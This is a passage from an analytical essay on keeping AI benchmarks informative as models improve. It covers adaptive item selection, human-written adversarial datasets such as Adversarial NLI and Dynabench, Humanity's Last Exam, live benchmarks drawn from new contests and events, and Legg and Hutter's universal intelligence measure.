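Li and colleagues tested the same assumption on school science questions. They calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in the ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that item difficulties carried over well between translations of school mathematics problems but less well between translations of MMLU, and that discrimination depended more on the language.

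The most important and hardest case is a new model that is stronger than all the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from at most 50 items, on 19 benchmarks, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best existing method, which uses item response theory, had about 30% less error than a simple average over random items. When the old models were all weaker, none of the existing methods consistently beat that average. This evidence is indirect because the methods did not adapt their questions to the model, but like adaptive methods, they depend on patterns in old models' answers.

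Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot separate those that are merely hard for a stronger model from those that are nearly impossible. They recommend recalibrating the test regularly with newer models.

Calibration also needs many models whose answers are independent. Even with 102 independent models, an item that one model solved is hard to distinguish from an item that three solved. Adding closely related models helps less than their number suggests, as does adding items from the same template. Li and colleagues included 321 models from the Mixtral family. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models at four randomness settings each, which gave 84 sets of answers but far less evidence than 84 different models would.

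The items must also be independent, meaning that two models of equal ability should not differ systematically on a whole group of them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that independence fails when items paraphrase each other, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. The test then stops too early because its estimated precision is too high. *Enough is enough*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a correction factor to the total information for this reason.

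### Adjusting a generator's difficulty

A generator with a difficulty setting can also adapt to a model, but it makes new items instead of choosing existing ones. It can delay saturation longer than any finite pool can, for instance by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, though it is still limited to the kinds of items it can produce.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine the two approaches. A new model first takes an adaptive test on a calibrated pool. If the model is too strong or too weak for that pool, a search program makes new items that it passes about half the time, unlike items written to make a model fail. To test instruction following, the program takes one of 823 writing requests and adds up to three of 83 constraints, such as a limit on length. There are about 76 million ways to combine a request with three constraints, though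 not all of them are compatible. Every item still draws on these two lists, so the search can make the test harder but cannot add a kind of task that the designers left out.

Placing the new items on the old scale is also difficult. Wang and colleagues calibrate items by having nine reference models attempt each one 40 times. In their version of the formula, where $a = 1$, a reference model three units below an item's difficulty would pass about two of its 40 attempts. If that model is the best of the nine, the item's estimated difficulty depends on a handful of lucky passes. The scale is therefore least certain for models far stronger than the reference models, and new items are most needed for those stronger models.

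## Items written by people to defeat a model

People can come up with something new, whereas a generator recombines parts that its designer supplied and an adaptive test chooses among existing items. In adversarial collection, people write items to fool a particular model, and once developers have trained a better one, the writers can try to fool that too.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark this way for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether a passage makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and could keep trying, up to five times in the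 first round and ten in later rounds.

In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered that the passage didn't settle whether it was true.

When a statement fooled the model, two other people judged it, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only statements that passed this check. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained stronger models, partly on the new items, and made them the next target. The targets were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, leading language models of 2018 and 2019.

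| Round | Target | Passages from | Statements with a confirmed error | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

On the Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round rate fell to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues hoped the cycle could continue indefinitely and give researchers a "moving post" instead of a static benchmark that would saturate.

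Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, extended the method to a public website with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, recognising positive and negative opinions, and detecting hate speech. They trained analysts to write the hate speech items because the subject was too complex for casual workers. They also proposed measuring progress by how often people could fool a model. Across the four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the items were confirmed model errors. The 33% for NLI is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported for their three rounds, even though those rounds supplied almost all of the same data. Such rates probably depend a good deal on what counts as an attempt.

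The platform soon became less purely adversarial. *Dynaboard* (2021) added a service for scoring models, and its NLI score combined the three adversarial rounds with two ordinary test sets, SNLI and MNLI. *Dynatask* (2022) opened the platform to other researchers, who could set up a benchmark for any task and revise it when models saturated the first version.

### What writers can add, and what stays fixed

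Human writers are the best objection so far to premise 1 of the relocation argument, which concerns procedures with a finite description fixed in advance. Someone has to decide on the types of inference before a generator can produce them, but a worker could write about "what a chanting crowd believes" without anyone having put it on a list of topics. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the types of inference in the development sets by hand after the items had been written, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*.

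There is also some evidence that writers keep inventing new approaches when the target model improves. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected statements over 20 rounds. The workers' sentences became steadily more complex when the target was retrained after every round, but their complexity stayed about the same when the target was unchanged or there was none.

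But much of the procedure stays fixed. Every NLI item consists of a passage, a statement and one of three labels, so a worker could not, for example, ask the model to write a letter of condolence. Dynabench avoided tasks that require free writing because it is harder to establish that a model has written something wrong. Kiela and colleagues say that their question-answering format, in which every answer is a phrase from the passage, is not representative even of question answering about a given text. The researchers also choose the passages, write the instructions and recruit the workers, who are not representative of the general population.

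The target model also affects what people ask, because it determines which questions earn a bonus. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool one of two models, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled it. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and workers who noticed this would have stopped asking about them.

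The objection to premise 1 is therefore only partly right. The recruited writers can add kinds of items that the designers did not foresee, but only kinds that fit the format, that they think of, and that the current target model gets wrong.

### What repeated rounds can guarantee

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether this cycle must keep producing better models. They made generous assumptions. Developers can always find a model whose error rate on the current data is at most $\epsilon$, and writers can find all of the model's errors, in their natural proportions. The cycle is as follows:

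1. Developers fit a model to the current data.
2. Writers collect the items that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these errors, in equal parts, with the original data and the errors from every earlier round.
4. Developers fit a new model to the mixture, and the cycle repeats.

At the end, all the models vote on each item and the majority decides.

If $\epsilon$ were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of three models would be wrong about any item, so the vote would always be right.

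With a small positive $\epsilon$, some mistakes recur. The second model's data are half original items and half errors of the first model. An error rate of $\epsilon$ on the whole mixture allows it to fail on at most $2\epsilon$ of either half. The first model fails on at most $\epsilon$ of all items, so both fail on at most $\epsilon \times 2\epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$. The same reasoning gives $3\epsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\epsilon^2$ for the second and third. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so if the original data match the domain,

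$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

The error is thus of order $\epsilon^2$, with a constant of 11. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the guarantee is $11 \times 0.01 = 0.11$, which is no better than a single model. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is 0.0011, about a ninth of a single model's error.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can remain as high as $\epsilon^2/8$ however many rounds there are, so more rounds need not improve on this order. To illustrate their construction, let $\epsilon = 0.1$ and suppose that every model fails on the same small group of items, which makes up 0.125% of the domain. Each model also fails on another 2.375% of the domain, made up of different items each time. The recurring items are then only 5% of every batch of errors, so a new model can get all of them wrong and still keep its error rate on the mixture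 below 10%. This can go on for twenty rounds, with the writers reporting the same recurring items and the vote getting them wrong in every round.

Each older batch also makes up a smaller share of the mixture as new ones are added. Once the mixture has ten equal parts, a model could fail completely on one part and still have an error rate of only 10%. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a kind of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of models to lose old skills while learning new ones.

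A two-level design does better. It runs the three-round procedure three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes to the data, and a final vote combines the three results. This takes nine models and reduces the error to order $\epsilon^3$, or 0.001 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants. Shirali and colleagues prove that this design cannot guarantee $\epsilon^4$, the square of the earlier result.

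Wrong or arbitrary labels make this worse, because no model can learn them and they keep appearing among its errors. Suppose 5% of the items in a domain have random yes-or-no labels, and a model also fails on 1% of the domain for ordinary reasons. The model will disagree with about half of the random labels, so the writers will collect 2.5% of the domain as false errors and 1% as real ones, which makes about 71% of the new batch noise. Human checking, as in Adversarial NLI, should remove some of these false errors, but not those where people share a mistake.

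These results describe the worst case, but simulations suggest that it is plausible. When Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle with small neural networks on an image collection and on SNLI, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution existed.

The theory uses one fixed distribution to represent every item of interest. The writers find the model's errors within that distribution but never extend it. Because the theory assumes the domain is already specified, it cannot show whether people help when the domain is open-ended. It is also about whether a benchmark leads to better models, not whether its scores measure models well.

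### Training on adversarial items

The longest experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of ran for 20 rounds, and its results were more hopeful. Wallace and colleagues had workers write statements about ten passages with no model to fool, a fixed model to fool, or a model to fool that was retrained after every round. They trained models on each collection and tested them on almost 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, statements written with no model to fool were the best training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements meant to fool the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on statements written with no model to fool. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

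This fits the theory, which limits only what further rounds are guaranteed to achieve. The improvement did not carry over to outside datasets, where the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised study with 984 workers. BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than models trained on questions that had fooled BERT. This was true on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points on 6 of them. Training on adversarial questions mostly helped models answer other adversarial questions. RoBERTa, for instance, gained 6 to 9 points on three such sets. One round of collecting these questions may be too few, as Wallace and colleagues suspected.

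Both experiments concern training data, so they are only indirect evidence about tests. But they suggest that items written to fool a model come from a noticeably different distribution than ordinary items, so a model's score on them may not predict its performance on ordinary items well.

### Whether a collection of failures can be a benchmark

Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, accepts that adversarial collection is promising for training and for studying how models behave, but considers it "unfixably broken" for making test sets that consist entirely of one system's failures. That system scores zero by construction, and models that resemble it score low because they share its mistakes. He calls such effects ranking artefacts, meaning predictable patterns in a ranking that do not come from ability.

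Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that testing models on items a target model got wrong rewards developers for building models that are different from the target without being better. Suppose the target solves 90% of a domain, and the test consists of items it got wrong. A second model that corrects a fifth of the target's errors and makes no new ones solves 92% of the domain but scores 20% on the test. A third model that also solves 90% of the domain, but fails on entirely different items, scores 100%.

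Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary data, SNLI and MNLI, and tested both on each round of items written to defeat a model.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on the ordinary test and much better on the items written to defeat BERT, but worse on the items written to defeat RoBERTa in the second and third rounds. The gap in the second round, measured on 1,000 items, could be due to chance, but the gap in the third, measured on 1,200, is too large for that. Both models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing in those two rounds.

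Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used automatic filtering, which is cheaper than hiring writers, with each of 18 models in turn removing the easy items from four existing datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when tested on items filtered with its own base model.

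Some of the reshuffling may be noise, since scores that are all close to chance are easy to reorder. Stronger filters also left more items on which the original human annotators had disagreed. Those items might be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. They were cautious about the sets written by people, because the writers had tried to fool only two of the models they tested. The stronger models still did relatively well on those sets.

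Bowman also objects that making a test harder does not make it representative, which would be a problem even if the rankings were right. Bowman and Dahl point out that keeping only the questions a target model fails can remove from the test whole skills that the target has mastered but a later model might lack. The absolute score then means little, since a competent reader who makes occasional mistakes could get 0% on a test made up of those mistakes.

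Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their main defence is that the worst case matters more than the average when people depend on a system. This is a good reason to look for failures, but the test then shows only that a failure can happen. Estimating how often it happens in use requires a sample of that use.

They also recommend targeting several models with different designs, and their fourth NLI round used two. This should reduce the penalty for models that resemble any one target. It does not make the items representative, and Phang and colleagues expect disputed labels to remain a problem. Kiela and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee anything about future models. They advise also testing on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, ideally with naturally occurring items. That would restore much of the missing coverage, but the coverage would come from the ordinary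 items, not the adversarial ones.

Adversarial items cost about $1 each in Adversarial NLI, compared with 50 to 64 cents in two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues argue that the higher price may be worth paying if the tests last longer.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on what Bowman and Dahl call adversarial competitions, in which writers try to fool each of several models and the organisers compare how difficult this is. No model is then disadvantaged by being the only target. Kiela and colleagues wanted to track a similar measure, an error rate, but they expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers do, so the result still depends on who the writers are.

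### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed to the exam, which had 3,000 questions in over 100 subjects. The organisers tried proposed questions on leading models and kept those that the models failed (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

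Leading models at first scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because of how its questions were screened, so the scores were a poor measure of how much academic knowledge the models lacked. By August 2026, the highest score on *All evaluations*, a page run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the exam among its "legacy" evaluations and used a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. Scores from different sources are hard to compare. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people mix results for the full exam with results for its text-only questions, and many rankings leave out models that use tools.

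The exam took longer to saturate because its questions were screened against the models of the time, but its scores don't measure the share of expert questions a model can answer. Suppose the screening models could answer 80% of the questions that experts thought of. A new model that answers all of those and 55% of the rest would answer 91% of the experts' original questions.

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Screening makes such mistakes more common, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. The exam's format is also as fixed as that of Adversarial NLI. The questions are academic, with short or multiple-choice answers that a program can grade, so an expert could not contribute a month-long research project.

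*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for models' failures on tasks that people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time on repeated attempts at groups of related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%.

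The benchmark came with a three-week public competition offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Contributors may well find kinds of failure that the designers missed. But because the prizes reward people for finding failures, the number of entries will not measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

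## Items taken from new documents and events

Live benchmarks, which are meant to use questions newer than models' training data, mostly draw on material such as programming contest problems, newspaper articles and research papers, which people produced for other purposes. Some include questions about events that have not happened yet.

### Contests, articles and papers

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests programming with 511 problems from three contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest. The dates let anyone limit a model's test to problems that appeared after its training data ends. A program checks each solution against an average of 17 test cases, and the solution has to pass all of them.

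The dates also help to detect contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score has a standard error of about 11 points, but chance cannot explain a fall that large. Harder problems cannot explain it either, since GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 showed no drastic change over the same months. All the models' results on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, so contamination seems to have affected LeetCode much more than AtCoder.

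*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects. Three quarters of its 1,000 questions use outside material. In one task, a program puts spelling mistakes into the abstract of a recent research paper, and the model must restore the original. In another, the model reorders the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary. The remaining questions are mostly puzzles and calculations from generators. Programs score all the answers. The plan is to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest, and to keep the new ones private for a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of leading results, describes the same replacement rate and counts 58 models and 21 tasks on LiveBench.

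White and colleagues call their benchmark "contamination-limited" because some questions date from November 2023 and have hardly changed since. They also report that model rankings stayed almost identical from one version to the next, with a rank correlation above 0.997. Successive versions shared roughly nine in ten questions, so some of this stability is to be expected.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, describes ArxivRoll, a benchmark that replaces all its items at once every six months. A program makes the new multiple-choice items from papers on the preprint website arXiv. The model has to choose the right order for shuffled sentences, fit missing sentences into gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. The organisers use each set once and then publish it so that others can check the results.

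Liang and colleagues also try to measure how much older tests flatter a model. They compare its score $p$ on a public benchmark with its score $c$ on new items from the same field, using

$$\frac{2(p-c)}{p+c}$$

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the new one gets 0.67. Their full measure averages this value over several pairs of tests and adds a similar term for tests without a counterpart. It ranged from 0.48 for Llama-3.1-70B to 1.41 for Qwen2.5-72B, which they interpret as severe overestimation.

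That interpretation is doubtful because a model that had seen neither test would also get a positive value if the new items were harder. The setup probably made the problem worse by cutting off every answer after 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. Guessing on the four-option ordering items would give 25%, but Qwen2.5-72B scored only 18% to 22%, depending on the field. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. Many answers probably ran over the limit or came in a form that the scoring program did not accept, and each such failure makes the model look more as if it had seen test items beforehand.

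The items were not new to every model either. The published results are for the 2024b edition, but the models tested include Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, which came out in 2025. Their developers could have trained them on the papers, which contain all the correct answers. A recent date is also an imperfect safeguard because new material can repeat old material. Chen and colleagues warn that contest problems are likely to reappear in later contests.

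New questions do not prevent saturation unless they also get harder. For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues took AtCoder problems only from beginners' contests, because the models of the time could solve so few of the harder ones. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed LiveCodeBench among its "legacy" evaluations, along with fixed tests such as MMLU-Pro. It may have done so because problems at that level had become too easy for models.

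### Questions about the future

Forecasting questions offer the strongest protection against contamination, because the answer does not yet exist when the model is tested. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting programs compete with each other and with people. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Participants give probabilities, and they score better the more probability they gave to what happened.

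According to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 questions that season, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. They chose the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, which kept lucky guesses on the shared questions from affecting which bots were chosen. They then combined each team's forecasts into one and compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions.

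The professional forecasters led the AI team by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead was 0.26 points in the summer. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, 0.26 points is roughly the difference between assigning 70.2% and 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the result would also fit a true lead of six points for either team. The four best individual forecasters were all people. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

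Nobody can leak the outcome of a future event, but a bot can copy somebody else's forecast. ForecastBench shows participants the current price on a prediction market, which is a forecast. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by repeating the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better.

Models also differ in how recent their training data is. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared models whose training data ended at different times between June 2025 and May 2026. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 did better partly because its training data included news from spring 2026, even without any outcomes. An evaluator who wants to know which model has better judgement would have to allow for this difference.

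### New content and new kinds of task

An item can be new in content, with facts, words or numbers that no earlier item had, or new in kind, requiring something that no earlier item required. LiveBench's spelling task gets new content from the abstracts of newly posted papers. A future abstract may describe a newly discovered particle, but the task will still be to correct the spelling and change nothing else.

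Each of these benchmarks takes its content from new documents and events, but its designers choose the source, the question format and how to check answers. Those choices permanently exclude some tasks.

| Benchmark | What is new | What stays fixed | Examples of tasks that cannot appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Contest problems | Three websites, a limit on difficulty, automatic tests | Problems with pictures or several correct answers |
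| LiveBench | Articles, abstracts, film plots, data tables, contest problems | Question formats, answers that a program can check | Writing a travel guide |
| ArxivRoll | Research papers | Three multiple-choice formats, passages with few formulas | Finding the error in a proof |
| FutureEval | Events | Probabilities for outcomes known within months | Forecasting the next ten years |

The need for a checkable answer can change a task completely. White and colleagues wanted to use International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require proofs, but did not trust a program to grade proofs. They therefore removed some formulas from a published proof and asked models to put them back in the right places. They expect a model that can write the proof to manage this "far easier" task. A model that manages it may still be unable to write the proof, so a high score is weak evidence that a model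 can write proofs.

Expert judges can remove this restriction. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. About 30 referees graded the full proofs without knowing which system had written them. But with only ten problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The design also excludes unsolved problems and those whose known proof is longer than 12 pages.

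Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus' forecasting questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells the work of human forecasters, but the objection is sound. A four-month tournament cannot show who is better at predicting the next decade. The main tournaments also do not require bots to update their forecasts, so they may not test whether a bot revises them sensibly as news comes in.

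A live benchmark can fix the format of its questions without fixing the kind of thinking they require. A new contest problem may be one that no standard method solves, and a yes-or-no question may concern an institution or a disease that did not exist when the designers chose the format. This is an advantage over a generator, whose designer has to supply every pattern in advance. However, nobody controls how often such items appear, and a few of them hardly affect an average over a hundred questions. On most forecasting questions, expecting things to stay as they are may well improve the score. Metaculus reminds its bots in their standard prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

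### Comparing results from different rounds

New items also make scores harder to compare. Suppose model A scores 60% on a spring set and model B scores 66% on an autumn set. If a change in difficulty moves every model's score by the same amount, then

$$66 - 60 = (a_B - a_A) + (e_{\text{autumn}} - e_{\text{spring}})$$

where $a$ is a model's ability and $e$ is how easy a set is, both in percentage points. The two scores give only the sum of the two differences. If the autumn set is eight points easier, B is actually two points worse than A.

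Running both models on both sets separates ability from difficulty. The results might be as follows.

| | Spring set | Autumn set |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 67% |
| Model B | 59% | 66% |

B is one point behind on each set, and the autumn set is seven points easier. If B had instead scored 70% on the spring set, it would be ten points ahead there and still one point behind on the autumn set. A likely explanation would be that B, the newer model, had trained on the spring questions. The autumn results are the safer comparison because those questions are new to both models.

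White and colleagues make their questions harder over time, so they have to rerun every model after each update. Rerunning them costs money and is possible only while developers still offer their old models. To limit the cost, they planned to keep only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard. Jain and colleagues compare models only on problems that are new to all of them. Because of the DeepSeek leak, they dropped all problems from before September 2023, which left 349 of 511.

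A cheaper method is to repeat some items. Suppose 100 questions appear in both sets, and A gets 60 of them right in spring while B gets 62 right in autumn. These results suggest that B is two points better than A and that the autumn set is four points easier. But on 100 questions, the difference between two models can have a standard error of up to seven points. The shared questions have also been in use since spring, so they may have leaked. If five of B's 62 correct answers came from a leak, B is three points worse than A. Using more shared questions would make the estimate more precise but give developers more old questions to train on. Keeping the questions secret helps only in part, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to the company's servers.

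Neither method works well for forecasting, because a newer model's training data may include the outcomes of last season's questions. FutureEval instead compares seasons by having bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. A hard season lowers both groups' scores, so it affects the difference between them less. If the professionals were about equally good in each season, the bots' progress since 2025 is real.

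Scores measured against a changing reference value can show false trends. ForecastBench publishes an index that expresses each score relative to such a value. *The Copier Line* points out that the human superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score had not changed since July 2024. The reference value had risen by 36.9%.

### What outside input does to premise 1

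Premise 1 of the relocation argument concerns procedures that are fixed in advance and have a finite description. For a live benchmark, let $W_t$ be what the world produces in period $t$, and let $F$ be the rules that turn it into items. The test for that period is

$$\mathcal{D}_t = F(W_t)$$

The rules for turning new documents and events into test items have a finite description, but nobody can describe next year's papers or elections today. Unlike a generator's rules, these rules alone do not determine which items can appear or how probable each one is, so premise 2 fails as well.

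Even so, $F$ must be able to produce every item. If $F$ accepts only answers that a program can check, no event will add the travel guide to the test. The relocation argument can therefore rest on a weaker claim than premises 1 and 2 in their original form, namely that fixed rules set an outer limit on the items and that an open-ended domain contains tasks beyond that limit. This claim holds for all the live benchmarks described here. Outside input makes the content of their items open-ended, and sometimes the reasoning the items require, but the range of tasks stays limited.

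That range can still grow if people rewrite $F$. LiveBench had six categories in 2024 and seven by May 2026 because its maintainers decided to add one.

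## Generators meant to cover every task

Live benchmarks and human writers get around premise 2 of the relocation argument by bringing in outside material. One could also challenge the premise with a fixed generator that draws from all possible programs. Any task that a computer can set and score corresponds to one of these programs, so the generator leaves no such task out.

### Universal intelligence

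Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a definition of machine intelligence on this idea. They start from the informal notion of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is an interactive task in which the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 in response. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will show heads, and earns a reward whenever it is right. Always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would notice if they were biased.

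The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

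Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so some must get more weight than others. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, on an intelligence test, the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

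By this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It weights all computable environments the same way the test does and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

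$\Upsilon$ is in effect a generator score whose support includes every task that a program can set and score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, think that practically any problem fits the framework, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. The program for the novel would have to contain something that can judge novels, so it would be very long and get very little weight, but $\Upsilon$ would still include it. If they are right, the generator leaves out no kind of task, so the relocation argument has to rest on the item distribution.

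Nobody can calculate this score, because $K$ is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a definition, not a test. They say that any test could only use a finite sample of environments.

### A test that adapts to anyone

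In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to turn the definition into a practical test for any machine, person or animal. They found problems besides the impossible calculation. Many short programs make useless tests, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. The score also depends mostly on very simple environments. In their illustration, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits account for about 95% of the weight.

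They therefore replaced $K$ with a computable measure that also takes account of how long a program needs to respond. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and admitted only environments in which random actions average zero and the agent can always still affect its reward. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity $\xi$ to 1 and the playing time $\tau$ to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between $\xi - 1$ and $\xi$.
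3. Let the test taker play for the time $\tau$ and record the average reward $r$.
4. Change $\xi$ to $\xi(1 + r/2)$ and multiply $\tau$ by 1.5.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out or someone stops the test. The score is the average of all the rewards.

At complexity 8, for example, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10, and −0.5 lowers it to 6. The level comes from the programs, so the test needs no calibration on earlier test takers, unlike adaptive tests based on item response theory. But complexity is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that Go has simpler rules than chess, and that an environment can be complex just because it begins with a thousand patternless steps.

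The tiny starting time accommodates very fast programs, but it makes the test inefficient for people. An hour on this schedule fits about 53 environments. Someone who needs a second to act could not act in the first 35, and those zeros would stay in the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let testers who know something about the test taker start with a longer time, and they also describe a version that counts moves instead of time.

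They reported no experiments, but they and several colleagues later tried a prototype on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action works in each situation. Legg and Veness report that the environments had only three, six or nine states and that the people did no better than the algorithm. They suspect that the environments' random patterns suited a computer better than a person. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". This counts against the prototype more than against the definition, because the prototype's small environments were far from universal.

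The designers also found that giving every environment some probability did not produce the tasks they wanted. Human intelligence developed among other intelligent beings, but a random program will almost never contain any, so such beings would appear in practice only if a designer made them more probable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore suggest putting other agents of similar ability into the environments. The team later proposed a "more realistic" distribution of environments, according to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the website of the anYnt project, which produced the test.

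### Sampling programs at random

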